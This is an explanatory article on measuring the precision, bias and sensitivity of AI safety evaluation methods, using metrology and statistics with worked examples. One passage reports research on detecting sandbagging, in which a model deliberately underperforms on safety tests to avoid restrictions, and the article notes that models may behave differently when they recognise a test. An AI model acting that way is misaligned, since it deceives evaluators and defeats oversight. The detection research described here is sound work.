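# Measuring the precision, bias and sensitivity of AI safety evaluation methods

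## What is measured when an evaluation method is itself tested?

An AI safety evaluation is a procedure for finding out whether an AI model does something harmful, and how often. The usual kind sends a language model a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers, and produces a figure such as "12% of answers were harmful". Developers, government institutes and outside auditors rely on such figures when they judge whether a model is fit for release. The figure depends on the procedure as well as the model, and researchers can test the procedure much as they would test a thermometer, by applying it to something that stays the same and checking the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls the evaluation of an evaluation method "meta-evaluation".

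Two evaluation methods can disagree about the same model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used three language models to grade answers to HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The average rate of harmful answers was 14.2% with GLM-5 as the grader, 7.9% with Anthropic's Sonnet and 8.6% with MiniMax M2. GLM-5 had different instructions from the other two, so its higher rate could come from the grader or from the wording. With Sonnet as the only grader, switching among 12 wordings of its instructions moved the harmful rate by up to 24.2 percentage points.

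When one method puts a model's rate of harmful responses at 14% and another puts it at 8%, a developer who wants to know which to believe needs to test both methods on a model or set of responses whose true rate is already known by other means. Running each method again shows only whether its results are stable, and a method can be consistently wrong. Adding a third grader shows which two agree, but not whether they are right. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of how models respond to indirect language about self-harm, found gaps of 0.5 to 7.8 points between three automated graders scoring the same responses, and cautions that agreement among automated graders does not establish agreement with human assessors.

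### What a method consists of

An evaluation method is the whole chain that leads from a model to a number or a verdict, and every link can add error.

- The test items are a sample. A 200-question benchmark is one draw from all the questions its makers could have asked, and another draw would rank models somewhat differently, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out.
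- Prompting covers the wording and the format of the answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that measured safety shifts by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical items, depending on whether the model picks from listed options or answers freely. One model went from 90% to 99% on a bias benchmark that way. The two formats also had different scoring (a program extracted the chosen option, a language model graded the free answers), so the gap belongs to the protocol as a whole.
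- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits its tasks or calls it several times. Of the three that Gringras tried, two left the pooled results within 2 points of the bare model. The third, map-reduce, hands pieces of a question to several copies of the model and merges their answers, and it lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Its splitting step dropped the answer options from most of the pieces, so the scaffold had changed the question format too.
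- Sampling matters because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and the same prompt can draw a refusal on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday. Most evaluations nevertheless run each prompt once, according to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026). That study also found the access route to matter: with web search off, answers through the chat window were less accurate than answers through the programming interface.
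- The grader is the person, program or language model that scores an answer. Many papers call it a judge. The ensemble of graders behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models against prompts built to defeat their safeguards, passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, and this was the best balance among the candidates.
- Aggregation turns the scored answers into one figure. If a model gives a harmful answer on 10% of independent attempts, a method that counts attempts will arrive at 10%, and a method that fails a prompt when any of ten attempts succeeds will arrive at 65%.

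To find out which link is at fault, a tester has to keep the model fixed. A checkpoint is one saved set of model weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. A reading is the result of applying one evaluation method once to one checkpoint.

The estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluator wants to estimate, such as the chance of a harmful answer to a specified kind of prompt. Metrologists, who study measurement, call it the "measurand", which the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The *Vocabulary* adds that any definition has limited detail, so some uncertainty remains however carefully the measurement is made. This uncertainty is probably large for "harmful answer". In Zhang's results, rewording the grader's instructions changed the rate most for copyright requests and not at all for harassment.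 The versions may have differed over what counts as a copyright harm, though the figures cannot prove this. The two aggregation rules above are a clearer example, since 10% and 65% are correct values for different quantities. When two methods disagree, the first thing to check is therefore whether they share an estimand, because if they don't, both may be correct.

A reference value is an independently established value of the estimand, against which a tester can check a reading. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) allows four sources for one: scientific theory, certification by a national or international organisation, a consensus from collaborative experiments, and, when none of these is available, the mean of a specified population of measurements. AI evaluation has few reference values from the first two sources, although researchers can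 train a model to have a known property and use that. The fourth source is easy to use, for example by averaging five graders' scores, but any mistake the graders share becomes part of the reference value.

### Precision and bias in numbers

Take a checkpoint whose true rate of harmful answers is 12%, and let two methods each read it three times.

| | Readings (%) | Average | Estimated bias | Standard deviation |
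|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 9, 10, 9 | 9.3 | −2.7 | 0.6 |
| Method B | 8, 15, 13 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

ISO defines precision as "closeness of agreement between independent test results obtained under stipulated conditions". Precision does not depend on the true value, and A is much more precise than B. Bias is the difference between the long-run average of a method's readings and the true value, though in practice ISO uses the reference value in place of the true value. (This is unrelated to social prejudice, which some benchmarks aim to measure.) A is more biased than B. Without the 12%, the six readings would show only the relative bias, which is that A reads 2.7 points below B on average, and not which method is off. A paired comparison, which runs two methods on the same checkpoint and if possible the same items, can measure only relative bias when there is no reference value.

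Which method is better depends on how many readings are taken. If the table's figures hold in the long run, the typical error of a single reading is 2.7 points for A and 3.6 for B, so A is the better choice when only one reading is possible. Averaging three readings lowers B's typical error to 2.1 points and leaves A's unchanged, because averaging reduces scatter but not bias.

The standard error is the amount by which an average would typically change if someone took the whole set of readings again. For independent readings, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, which gives 0.3 points for A and 2.1 for B. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the average, calculated by a procedure that captures the method's own long-run average in 95 of 100 repetitions. With only three readings, the procedure has to allow a wider margin, and it gives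 7.9 to 10.8 for A and 3.0 to 21.0 for B. A's interval is narrow but excludes the true value. B's interval is so wide that its apparent lack of bias may be due to chance.

Published intervals have the same limit. *VEILED-SH* states that its intervals describe sampling uncertainty with the graders held fixed, so they would not widen if all three graders were wrong.

The scatter a tester finds also depends on what varies between readings, which is why precision is defined under "stipulated conditions". Repeatability is precision under ISO's conditions of the same method, operator, equipment and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision across different laboratories, operators and equipment. For a language model, testing repeatability might mean rerunning the same script on the same afternoon, while testing reproducibility might mean giving the written protocol to another institute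 with its own servers and copy of the grader. Statisticians split the total scatter into variance components, one for each source.

Both kinds of error can hide a real change. Suppose the true rate rises from 12% to 15% in the next version of the model. Two single readings by method B differ by about 5 points by chance alone, so if its errors follow a bell curve, the new version will look safer than the old one more than a quarter of the time. Method A's error matters at a threshold. If the developer's limit is 11%, the original checkpoint should fail because its true rate is 12%, but it passes on every one of A's readings.

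A constant bias would at least cancel when A reads both versions, since a rise from 9 to 12 is the same size as a rise from 12 to 15. The MLCommons benchmark relies on this. Its makers advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, and grade each system relative to a fixed reference under the same graders to absorb part of the error common to both. Errors that differ between the systems don't cancel. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two systems with identical true rates will generally get different scores if the grader's error rates differ between them. The paper cites evidence of effects that could produce such differences, including graders' preference for their own models' output and measured attack success that falls as answers get longer. Unequal error rates can also hide a real difference. Suppose a grader with no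 false alarms catches 90% of the harmful answers of an old version whose true rate is 12%, but only 60% of those of a new version whose true rate is 18%, perhaps because the new one phrases things more delicately. Both versions would then get a measured rate of 10.8%.

### Two meanings of sensitivity

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) entry *sensitivity of a measuring system* defines sensitivity as the change in an instrument's reading divided by the change in the quantity being measured. The entry distinguishes this from diagnostic sensitivity in medicine and from the limit of detection. In AI evaluation, "sensitivity" usually means something close to one of those two.

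The detection rate is the share of harmful answers, or of faulty models, that a method flags. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers or sound models that the method flags, since a grader that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest real difference that a method can reliably distinguish from random variation in its results. It depends on the number of items and repetitions as well as on the grader, so a method with a high detection rate can still have a large minimum detectable difference. For example, an excellent grader with 30 test items has a high detection rate but can't reliably detect a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 12% to 15%.

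The chemists' slope connects the two. Write *p* for the true rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate; then

$$\text{expected reading} = dp + f(1-p) = f + (d-f)\,p$$

The MLCommons ensemble's error rates give *d* = 0.836 and *f* = 0.379. If those rates held for every model, a model with a true rate of 12% would be measured at about 43%, mostly because of false alarms, and a model with a true rate of 24% would be measured at about 49%. The 12-point difference in true rates shrinks to a measured difference of 5.5 points, a slope of 0.46. If the evaluator has to ignore measured differences of less than 4 points because of scatter, the method can only distinguish models whose true rates are almost 9 points apart or more.

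### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms come from metrology. The part of ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, that defines them was first published in 1994, with a second edition in 2023. "Accuracy" once meant only how close a method's average was to the truth. Many people took it to include random error as well, so the standard now uses "accuracy" for the wider sense and "trueness" for the narrower one. According to its introduction, "trueness" was chosen because "bias" had met philosophical objections among doctors and lawyers. More recently, ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a 2025 third edition of the part on repeatability and reproducibility, and SIST's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) is a new draft of the companion vocabulary.

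Existing measurement standards fit AI evaluation in some respects. ISO limits its standard to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, which may be calculated from many observations. A harmful-answer rate over several hundred prompts is close enough to this, but a bare pass or fail is not. The standard also assumes that every laboratory measures an identical item. Copies of a checkpoint meet this assumption better than samples of ore can, though a model behind a company's interface may change without notice. JCGM notes that measuring can alter the thing measured, as a voltmeter can lower the voltage of the battery it is connected to. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it poses the same problem. The voltmeter's effect can be corrected using known internal resistances, but there is no known equivalent for correcting the model's result.

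Industry and medicine use routine experiments to measure these properties. In a gauge study, several operators measure the same manufactured parts repeatedly, so that engineers can separate the scatter due to gauge and operator from real differences between parts. Clinical researchers compare two instruments on the same patients, commonly with the plot that Bland and Altman popularised in 1986, which shows the difference between each pair of readings against their average. Psychologists and examiners have no reference value for intelligence, so they rely mainly on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. Reliability is related to precision, but a test can be precise without being reliable. If a benchmark has become so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks, its readings may repeat almost perfectly, yet Stanford AIMS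 Lab shows that its reliability for those models collapses.

AI evaluators adopted these ideas late. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024) described current practice as more art than science, and called for evaluations that give consistent results when rerun and for statistical guarantees like those aviation developed over decades. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai, Pangakis and colleagues (2024) drew on the social sciences to distinguish four levels: the background concept (such as harm), the systematised concept (a written account of what counts as a harmful answer), the measurement instrument, and the individual measurements. They argued there, and again in *Position* (2025), that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the systematised concept. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item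 Response Theory for AI Safety*, have since applied the examiners' statistics to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and found that about ten well-chosen items can replace several of the full benchmarks.

That result shows how efficiently an evaluator can reproduce a benchmark's score, but not whether the score was worth reproducing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that current safety benchmarks struggle to achieve either accuracy or precision, and that they measure a proxy of a proxy, since their makers first reduce safety to a set of scenarios and then reduce the scenarios to scores. Precision is the easier of the two to improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same textbook, regards reliability as solved, in the sense that good tools exist for measuring and improving it, but holds that no purely statistical procedure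 can determine whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

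## How does a paired comparison on one checkpoint work?

Now let A and B be two new methods, each applied once to the same checkpoint with the same test items. A measures the rate of harmful answers as 12% and B measures it as 9%. In a paired comparison, the evaluator analyses the 3-point difference rather than the two rates, because subtracting one measurement from the other removes the errors they share.

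Each reading is a sum of four parts:

$$A = T + b_A + u + e_A \qquad\qquad B = T + b_B + u + e_B$$

*T* is the true value of the estimand, and *b* is the method's bias. The item effect, *u*, is the amount by which this particular set of items raises or lowers the rate, compared with all the items the evaluator could have used. The noise, *e*, is whatever would come out differently if the evaluator repeated the reading with the same items. Subtraction gives

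$$A - B = (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The true value and the item effect have gone, and what remains is the relative bias plus some noise.

Suppose the true rate is 10%, A's bias is +1.0 points and B's is −1.5, the items add 0.6 to both readings, and the noise is +0.4 for A and −0.1 for B. The readings are then 12.0 and 9.0, and the gap of 3.0 consists of 2.5 points of relative bias and 0.5 of noise. If the true rate is instead 13% and the biases are −2.0 and −4.5, with the item effect and noise unchanged, the readings are again 12.0 and 9.0. The evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart from the readings, although B's bias is larger in magnitude than A's by 0.5 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

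Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly writes a model's score on one question as an expected score for that question plus a random part that averages zero. Miller uses this to compare two models on one evaluation. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels a constant bias and leaves the difference in true values. The same algebra applies to two methods on one model, except that the subtraction cancels the true value and leaves the difference between the methods' biases.

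An item effect cancels only if it is the same for both methods, and often part of it isn't. Zhang's rewordings of the grader's instructions mattered most for copyright requests, so the gap between two wordings would depend on how many copyright requests the benchmark contains. Statisticians call the part that differs between methods an interaction between item and method. The equations above have no separate term for it, so it is included in the gap.

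How much noise cancels depends on whether the two methods score the same answers. If A and B differ only in their graders, the evaluator can save the model's answers once and give both graders the same text, so both readings share the randomness in the answers. If the methods differ in their prompts or scaffolds, the evaluator has to generate separate answers for each. For example, suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 12% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and both graders are always correct. Their readings agree exactly on one saved set of answers, but typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points on two separately generated sets.

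### Why both methods must read the same checkpoint

If A reads one checkpoint and B reads another, the difference becomes

$$A - B = (T_1 - T_2) + (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

and no arithmetic on the two readings can separate the first bracket from the second. A difference between models can then pass for a property of the method.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026), found a case of this while looking for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on an evaluation. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model might fail safety tests on purpose to avoid restrictions, then show its real abilities once in use. One way to look for sandbagging is with an embedding-based lie detector. A program turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe,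 to separate the embeddings of deceptive text from those of honest text.

In an evaluation that mixed models, the probes detected 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When Lin and colleagues made the comparison within a single model, the detection rate fell to 2% (interval 0% to 8%). The probes had learned to identify which model had produced the text. They can therefore score well when the deceptive text comes mostly from one model and the honest text from another, but they can't tell whether a given model is sandbagging.

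Lin and colleagues also compared honest text from one model with honest text from another. The probes still separated the two with high accuracy, even though there was no deception to detect. The narrow interval around 89% did not reveal this problem, since more text from the same mixture of models would only have narrowed it further. They recommend that future work on detection use pairs from the same model and include baselines that compare honest text with honest text.

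A test in which the right answer is "no difference" is useful in any paired comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one from an earlier instrument for measuring how speed optimisations affect a model's output. The test compares two samples from the same model, so any consistent gap between them must come from the procedure.

Lin and colleagues' alternative, cross-context consistency, is to ask a model the same question in several ways and look for inconsistency, so the model serves as its own comparison. This caught 67% of sandbagging, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The detection rate is much lower than 89%, but it measures something closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

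### How much the pairing gains

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any two scores,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

When A and B are run on the same items, their results have a positive covariance, because some prompts draw harmful answers easily and both methods tend to flag those. Subtracting this covariance makes the difference between A and B less variable than it would be with separate sets of items, where there is no covariance to subtract. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If one candidate scores 50% and another scores 60%, the gap is better evidence that the second is stronger when both sat the same exam. If the second candidate sat last year's exam and the first sat this year's, last year's may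 have been easier.

Suppose the two readings of 12% and 9% come from 1,000 shared items, as follows.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

A yes-or-no score with rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which gives 0.1056 for A and 0.0819 for B. The covariance is the share of items that both methods flag minus the product of the two rates, or 0.07 − 0.12 × 0.09 = 0.0592. The variance of the difference on one item is therefore

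$$0.1056 + 0.0819 - 2(0.0592) = 0.0691$$

Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.83 percentage points. Leaving out the covariance gives 1.37. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points with pairing and from 0.3 to 5.7 without it. The evaluator would need about 2,700 separate items for each method to match the precision of 1,000 shared ones.

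Wang derives a shortcut for yes-or-no scores that uses only the disagreements. If *q*<sub>A</sub> is the share of items that only A flags and *q*<sub>B</sub> the share that only B flags, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2 = 0.05 + 0.02 - 0.03^2 = 0.0691$$

Published totals are not enough to determine the paired standard error. Two methods that flag 120 and 90 items could disagree on anywhere from 30 to 210 items, which would put the standard error between about 0.5 and 1.4 points. An evaluator can calculate it from the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the item scores, which is 0.64 here. Miller asks researchers to publish the correlation for this reason.

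These calculations treat the items as independent. If the 1,000 items were 100 requests in ten wordings each, they would contain much less information than 1,000 separate requests. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which groups related items together. On one reading-comprehension test, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. The formulas also assume that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars built on this assumption are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

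### McNemar's test, and which method is right

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no data in 1947. It ignores the 930 items on which A and B agree. If the two methods had the same underlying flagging rate, each of the 70 disagreements would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The actual split was 50 to 20, and the test statistic is

$$\frac{(50-20)^2}{50+20} = 12.9$$

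Values above 3.84 occur by chance only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 12.9 occurs about three times in 10,000. (Dividing the gap by its standard error and squaring gives 13.0 rather than 12.9, because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if there were no gap.)

When A and B disagree on only a few items, the difference between them can be significant under one version of McNemar's test but not under another. Suppose A alone flags 16 items and B alone flags 6. The ordinary version gives a p-value of 0.033, below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact conditional version gives 0.053, above it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the false-alarm rates and statistical power of the main versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They favour the ordinary version or the mid-*p* version, a compromise that gives 0.035 here, because the exact conditional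 version is too cautious.

The statistic can be large even when the gap is small. If the evaluator added 9,000 items on which A and B agreed, the gap would shrink from 3.0 points to 0.3, but the statistic would still be 12.9. The gap and its confidence interval are therefore more useful than the test alone.

Neither of them shows which method is right. The 50 items that only A flags may be harmful answers that B misses, or harmless answers that A flags wrongly. The true rate is 12% if A is right about every item, and 9% if B is. The table would also look the same if both methods had missed 100 harmful answers among the 860 they passed.

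An expert can find out which method makes fewer mistakes by reading only the 70 answers on which A and B disagree. On the other 930, A and B are either both right or both wrong, so these answers add the same number of mistakes to each method. Suppose the expert judges that 40 of the 50 answers only A flagged are harmful, and 5 of the 20 only B flagged. A is then right on 55 of the disputed answers and B on 15. The true rate of harmful answers remains unknown because nobody has checked the answers that both methods passed.

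### From one checkpoint to several

A 3-point gap between the two methods on one checkpoint may not hold on the next. An evaluator can check this by running both methods on several checkpoints. The first column here is the checkpoint from the example above.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (%) | 12 | 20 | 5 | 31 | 9 | 16 |
| B (%) | 9 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 8 | 13 |
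| Difference | 3 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 10.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 26.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.997, but two methods can correlate highly without being interchangeable, as Bland and Altman (1986) argued in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Correlation measures how closely the points follow any straight line, so it would be 1.0 even if one method always gave half the other's reading. It also rises when the subjects vary more. Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out, and found a correlation of 0.94 over all 17 people, but 0.88 among those below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. An evaluator who includes one very safe model and one very unsafe one will get a high correlation from almost any two methods.

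Their own approach uses the differences. The mean difference estimates the relative bias, and the limits of agreement, which are the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, should contain about 95% of the differences on similar subjects. For the two meters the mean difference was only −2.1 litres a minute, but the limits were about −80 and +76, far too wide for clinical use. For the six checkpoints the mean difference is 3.5 points and the standard deviation is 3.2, so the limits are

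$$3.5 \pm 1.96 \times 3.2 \approx -2.8 \text{ to } 9.8$$

Whether this is good enough depends on the decision. If a developer's release threshold is 10%, two methods that can differ by almost 10 points are not interchangeable. Bland and Altman advise deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable. With six checkpoints, the limits of agreement are only rough estimates. By the formula in the 1986 paper, the upper limit of 9.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16.

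A more serious problem is that limits of agreement assume the mean and spread of the differences stay the same over the whole range, as the review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* points out. That assumption fails for these checkpoints, because on Bland and Altman's plot the gap would rise steadily from 0 when the average reading is 5% to 9 points when it is 26.5%. (They plot the difference against the average because plotting it against either reading alone creates a false relationship.) The limits are too wide for safe models, and for a model with an average reading of 30% the expected gap is outside them.

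The formula for the expected reading in the previous section explains how this can happen. Suppose neither method raises false alarms, but A catches 90% of harmful answers and B catches 65%. At a true rate of 10%, their expected readings would be 9.0% and 6.5%, a gap of 2.5 points. At a true rate of 30%, they would be 27.0% and 19.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. Neither method has the same bias at every checkpoint, so the *b* in the measurement equation has to change with *T*.

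One remedy is to fit a straight line to the plot. For these six checkpoints, the expected gap is about 0.41 times the average reading, minus 2.2, and every point lies within one percentage point of the line. Another remedy is to take logarithms of the readings, which Bland and Altman suggest when the difference is proportional to the level. A's reading is then about 1.23 times B's on average, with limits of 0.96 to 1.58.

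Fitting a line to the plot can mislead when one method is far more precise than the other. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used* simulates data in which one method has almost no measurement error and the other reads too high at low values and too low at high ones. The standard analysis did not detect this pattern. An evaluator could have the same problem when comparing a noisy automated grader with a large and careful expert review.

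### What repeated readings add

The differences among the six checkpoints vary for two reasons. Each method has noise, and the relative bias changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. One reading per method can't separate these, but a second reading can, because subtracting two readings by the same method on the same checkpoint and items leaves only noise:

$$A_1 - A_2 = e_{A1} - e_{A2}$$

Suppose A's second readings are 13, 19, 5, 30, 9 and 15. The differences from the first set are −1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The sum of their squares, divided by twice the number of checkpoints, gives a noise variance of 4/12, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If B's second readings are 9, 14, 5, 22, 9 and 13, the same calculation gives 2/12, or about 0.4 points. Noise in a difference between A and B then has a variance of 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.5. The differences in the table have a variance of 10.3, so noise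 accounts for only about 5% of it. Averaging more readings would therefore hardly narrow the limits of agreement, and the evaluator would do better to find out why A and B diverge on harmful models.

Bland and Altman point out that poor repeatability limits how well two methods can agree. If an established method is noisy, even a perfect new one will not agree with it. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If repeated runs of A vary that much, the evaluator may learn nothing about B from a gap between A and B.

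The average difference between first and second readings should be close to zero. If it isn't, something changed between the two rounds, and the evaluator cannot use the readings to measure precision.

In 1948, Grubbs proposed a way to estimate an instrument's noise without repeats, by using a second instrument. If A and B have independent noise and respond equally to changes in the true value, their covariance across checkpoints comes only from real differences between the checkpoints, so subtracting it from A's total variance should leave A's noise variance. Lombard and Potgieter, who examine the proposal in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators*, warn that it often needs very large samples. For the six checkpoints, it gives 85.1 − 55.8 = 29.3 for A, which is almost 90 times the figure from the repeats, and 36.8 − 55.8 = −19.0 for B, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.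 The small sample contributes to these errors, but the main cause is that A responds more strongly than B to the same change in the true rate.

### What a third method adds

Repeats do not reveal consistent mistakes, such as a grader misreading one model's terse style. Comparing the results with a third method's can help expose these mistakes without a reference value. Clock specialists call this technique the three-cornered hat and use it when they have three clocks and no better one to check them against.

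The evaluator runs A, B and C on the same set of checkpoints and calculates the variance of the differences for each pair. If the methods' errors are independent, each of these is the sum of two error variances:

$$\sigma^2_{AB} = \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_B \qquad \sigma^2_{AC} = \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_C \qquad \sigma^2_{BC} = \sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_C$$

Three equations with three unknowns have one solution, which for A is

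$$\sigma^2_A = \frac{\sigma^2_{AB} + \sigma^2_{AC} - \sigma^2_{BC}}{2}$$

and the formulas for B and C follow the same pattern. If the three variances are 5 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 10 for B and C, the error variances are 4 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C. Their typical errors, apart from any constant bias, are therefore 2, 1 and 3 points. With only A and B, the evaluator would know that the two error variances add up to 5 and nothing about how to divide them.

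The formulas assume that the methods' errors are independent, which is hard to defend for automated graders. Suppose that all three methods have an error variance of 4, but A and B use graders built on the same language model, and their errors have a covariance of 3. The variance of the difference is then 2 for A and B and 8 for each of the other pairs. The formulas give error variances of 1 for A, 1 for B and 7 for C. C therefore looks much less precise than A and B, although all three are equally precise and C is the only one whose errors are independent of the others'.

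Weather researchers face the same difficulty with a closely related technique, triple collocation. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares two ways of estimating wind from satellite images with measurements from weather balloons. It describes the independence assumption as weakest between the two satellite methods, but notes that an error common to both shifts their estimates equally and so does not change their ranking. Likewise, an error shared by A and B in the example above would not change their ranking against each other, but it could change their ranking against C. The study excluded a fourth source, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, because ERA5 already incorporates the balloon data and one of the satellite products, which would have pushed its apparent error towards zero.

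An ensemble of graders can cause the same problem in AI evaluation. Suppose A and B have independent errors with a variance of 4 each, and the third method is the average of A and B. Its real error variance is 2, but the formula gives (2 + 2 − 8)/2 = −2. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013), which applies the technique to catalogues of radio sources in the sky, reports that it often fails in this way when the data are correlated. An evaluator can see that a negative variance is wrong, but would not notice the error in the example with A and B built on the same language model, because all three estimates were positive and plausible.

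A third method does not reveal constant bias either. If all three methods read 5 points too low, every difference between them stays the same. *SimpleClock* (2026), which uses the three-cornered hat to test satellite-controlled clocks for astronomy, notes that errors common to all three units cancel in every pairwise difference, so finding them requires a separate comparison with a traceable reference.

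## How precise is a reading when the model answers differently each time?

The last section used *e* for whatever would change if an evaluator repeated a reading on the same items. With a language model, much of that change occurs because the model picks its words partly at random. The item effect, *u*, comes from which prompts the evaluator happened to use. An evaluator needs to know the size of each, because repeating a run averages out *e* but does not reduce *u*.

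### Scatter from prompts and scatter from answers

Suppose a checkpoint gives a harmful answer half the time on one-fifth of all possible prompts, and never on the rest. Its true harmful rate is 10%. Score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and write *p*<sub>x</sub> for the chance of a harmful answer to prompt *x*. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single score into two parts:

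$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}_{\text{item variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\,p_x(1-p_x)\,]}_{\text{repeat variance}}$$

E stands for an average over prompts. Item variance, which Wang calls data noise, measures how much the prompts differ from one another. Repeat variance, which Wang calls prediction noise, measures how much the answers to one prompt differ. For this checkpoint, the item variance is 0.2(0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8(0 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and the repeat variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

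An evaluator who draws 500 prompts and takes one answer to each gets a standard error of √(0.09/500), or 1.3 percentage points. Rerunning the same 500 prompts would show a scatter of only 1.0 points, because the choice of prompts never changes. Other checkpoints with a 10% rate would behave differently on a rerun:

| Checkpoint's behaviour | Item variance | Repeat variance | Standard error, one run (points) | Scatter between reruns (points) |
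|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 10% of the time on every prompt | 0 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Harmful half the time on a fifth of prompts | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Always harmful on a tenth of prompts | 0.09 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

An evaluator can't tell these checkpoints apart from one run, because each has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to a randomly drawn prompt. The last checkpoint gives the same reading on every rerun, so someone who judged precision by reruns alone would wrongly conclude that its reading had no random error.

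Whether the standard error should include item variance depends on what is being estimated. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner cares only about those questions. A safety evaluator usually wants to know how the model will respond to prompts that users have yet to write, so the standard error should include item variance.

Two or more answers per prompt are enough to separate the components. The spread of answers within each prompt gives the repeat variance. The spread of the prompts' averages gives the item variance plus some leftover repeat variance, so with *K* answers per prompt

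$$\text{item variance} = \text{variance of prompt averages} - \frac{\text{repeat variance}}{K}$$

With five answers per prompt, the averages in the example have a variance of 0.05, of which 0.01 is leftover. Adding prompts doesn't remove this excess, because each prompt's average includes some of it. Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated item variance of a difference between two models was typically wrong by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

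### More prompts or more runs?

For a single reading, repeating each prompt soon adds little precision. In the example, going from one answer per prompt to ten cuts the standard error from 1.34 points to 0.95, and an unlimited number would only cut it to 0.89.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. An automatic test suite scored the programs, so grading added little noise. Unlimited repeats could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time, so there was little variation for repeats to average out.

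Those figures apply to programming at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Zhou and colleagues warn that the limit would be higher for a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. In the example here, where the outcome on a fifth of the prompts is a coin toss, repeating the prompts could narrow the interval by a third.

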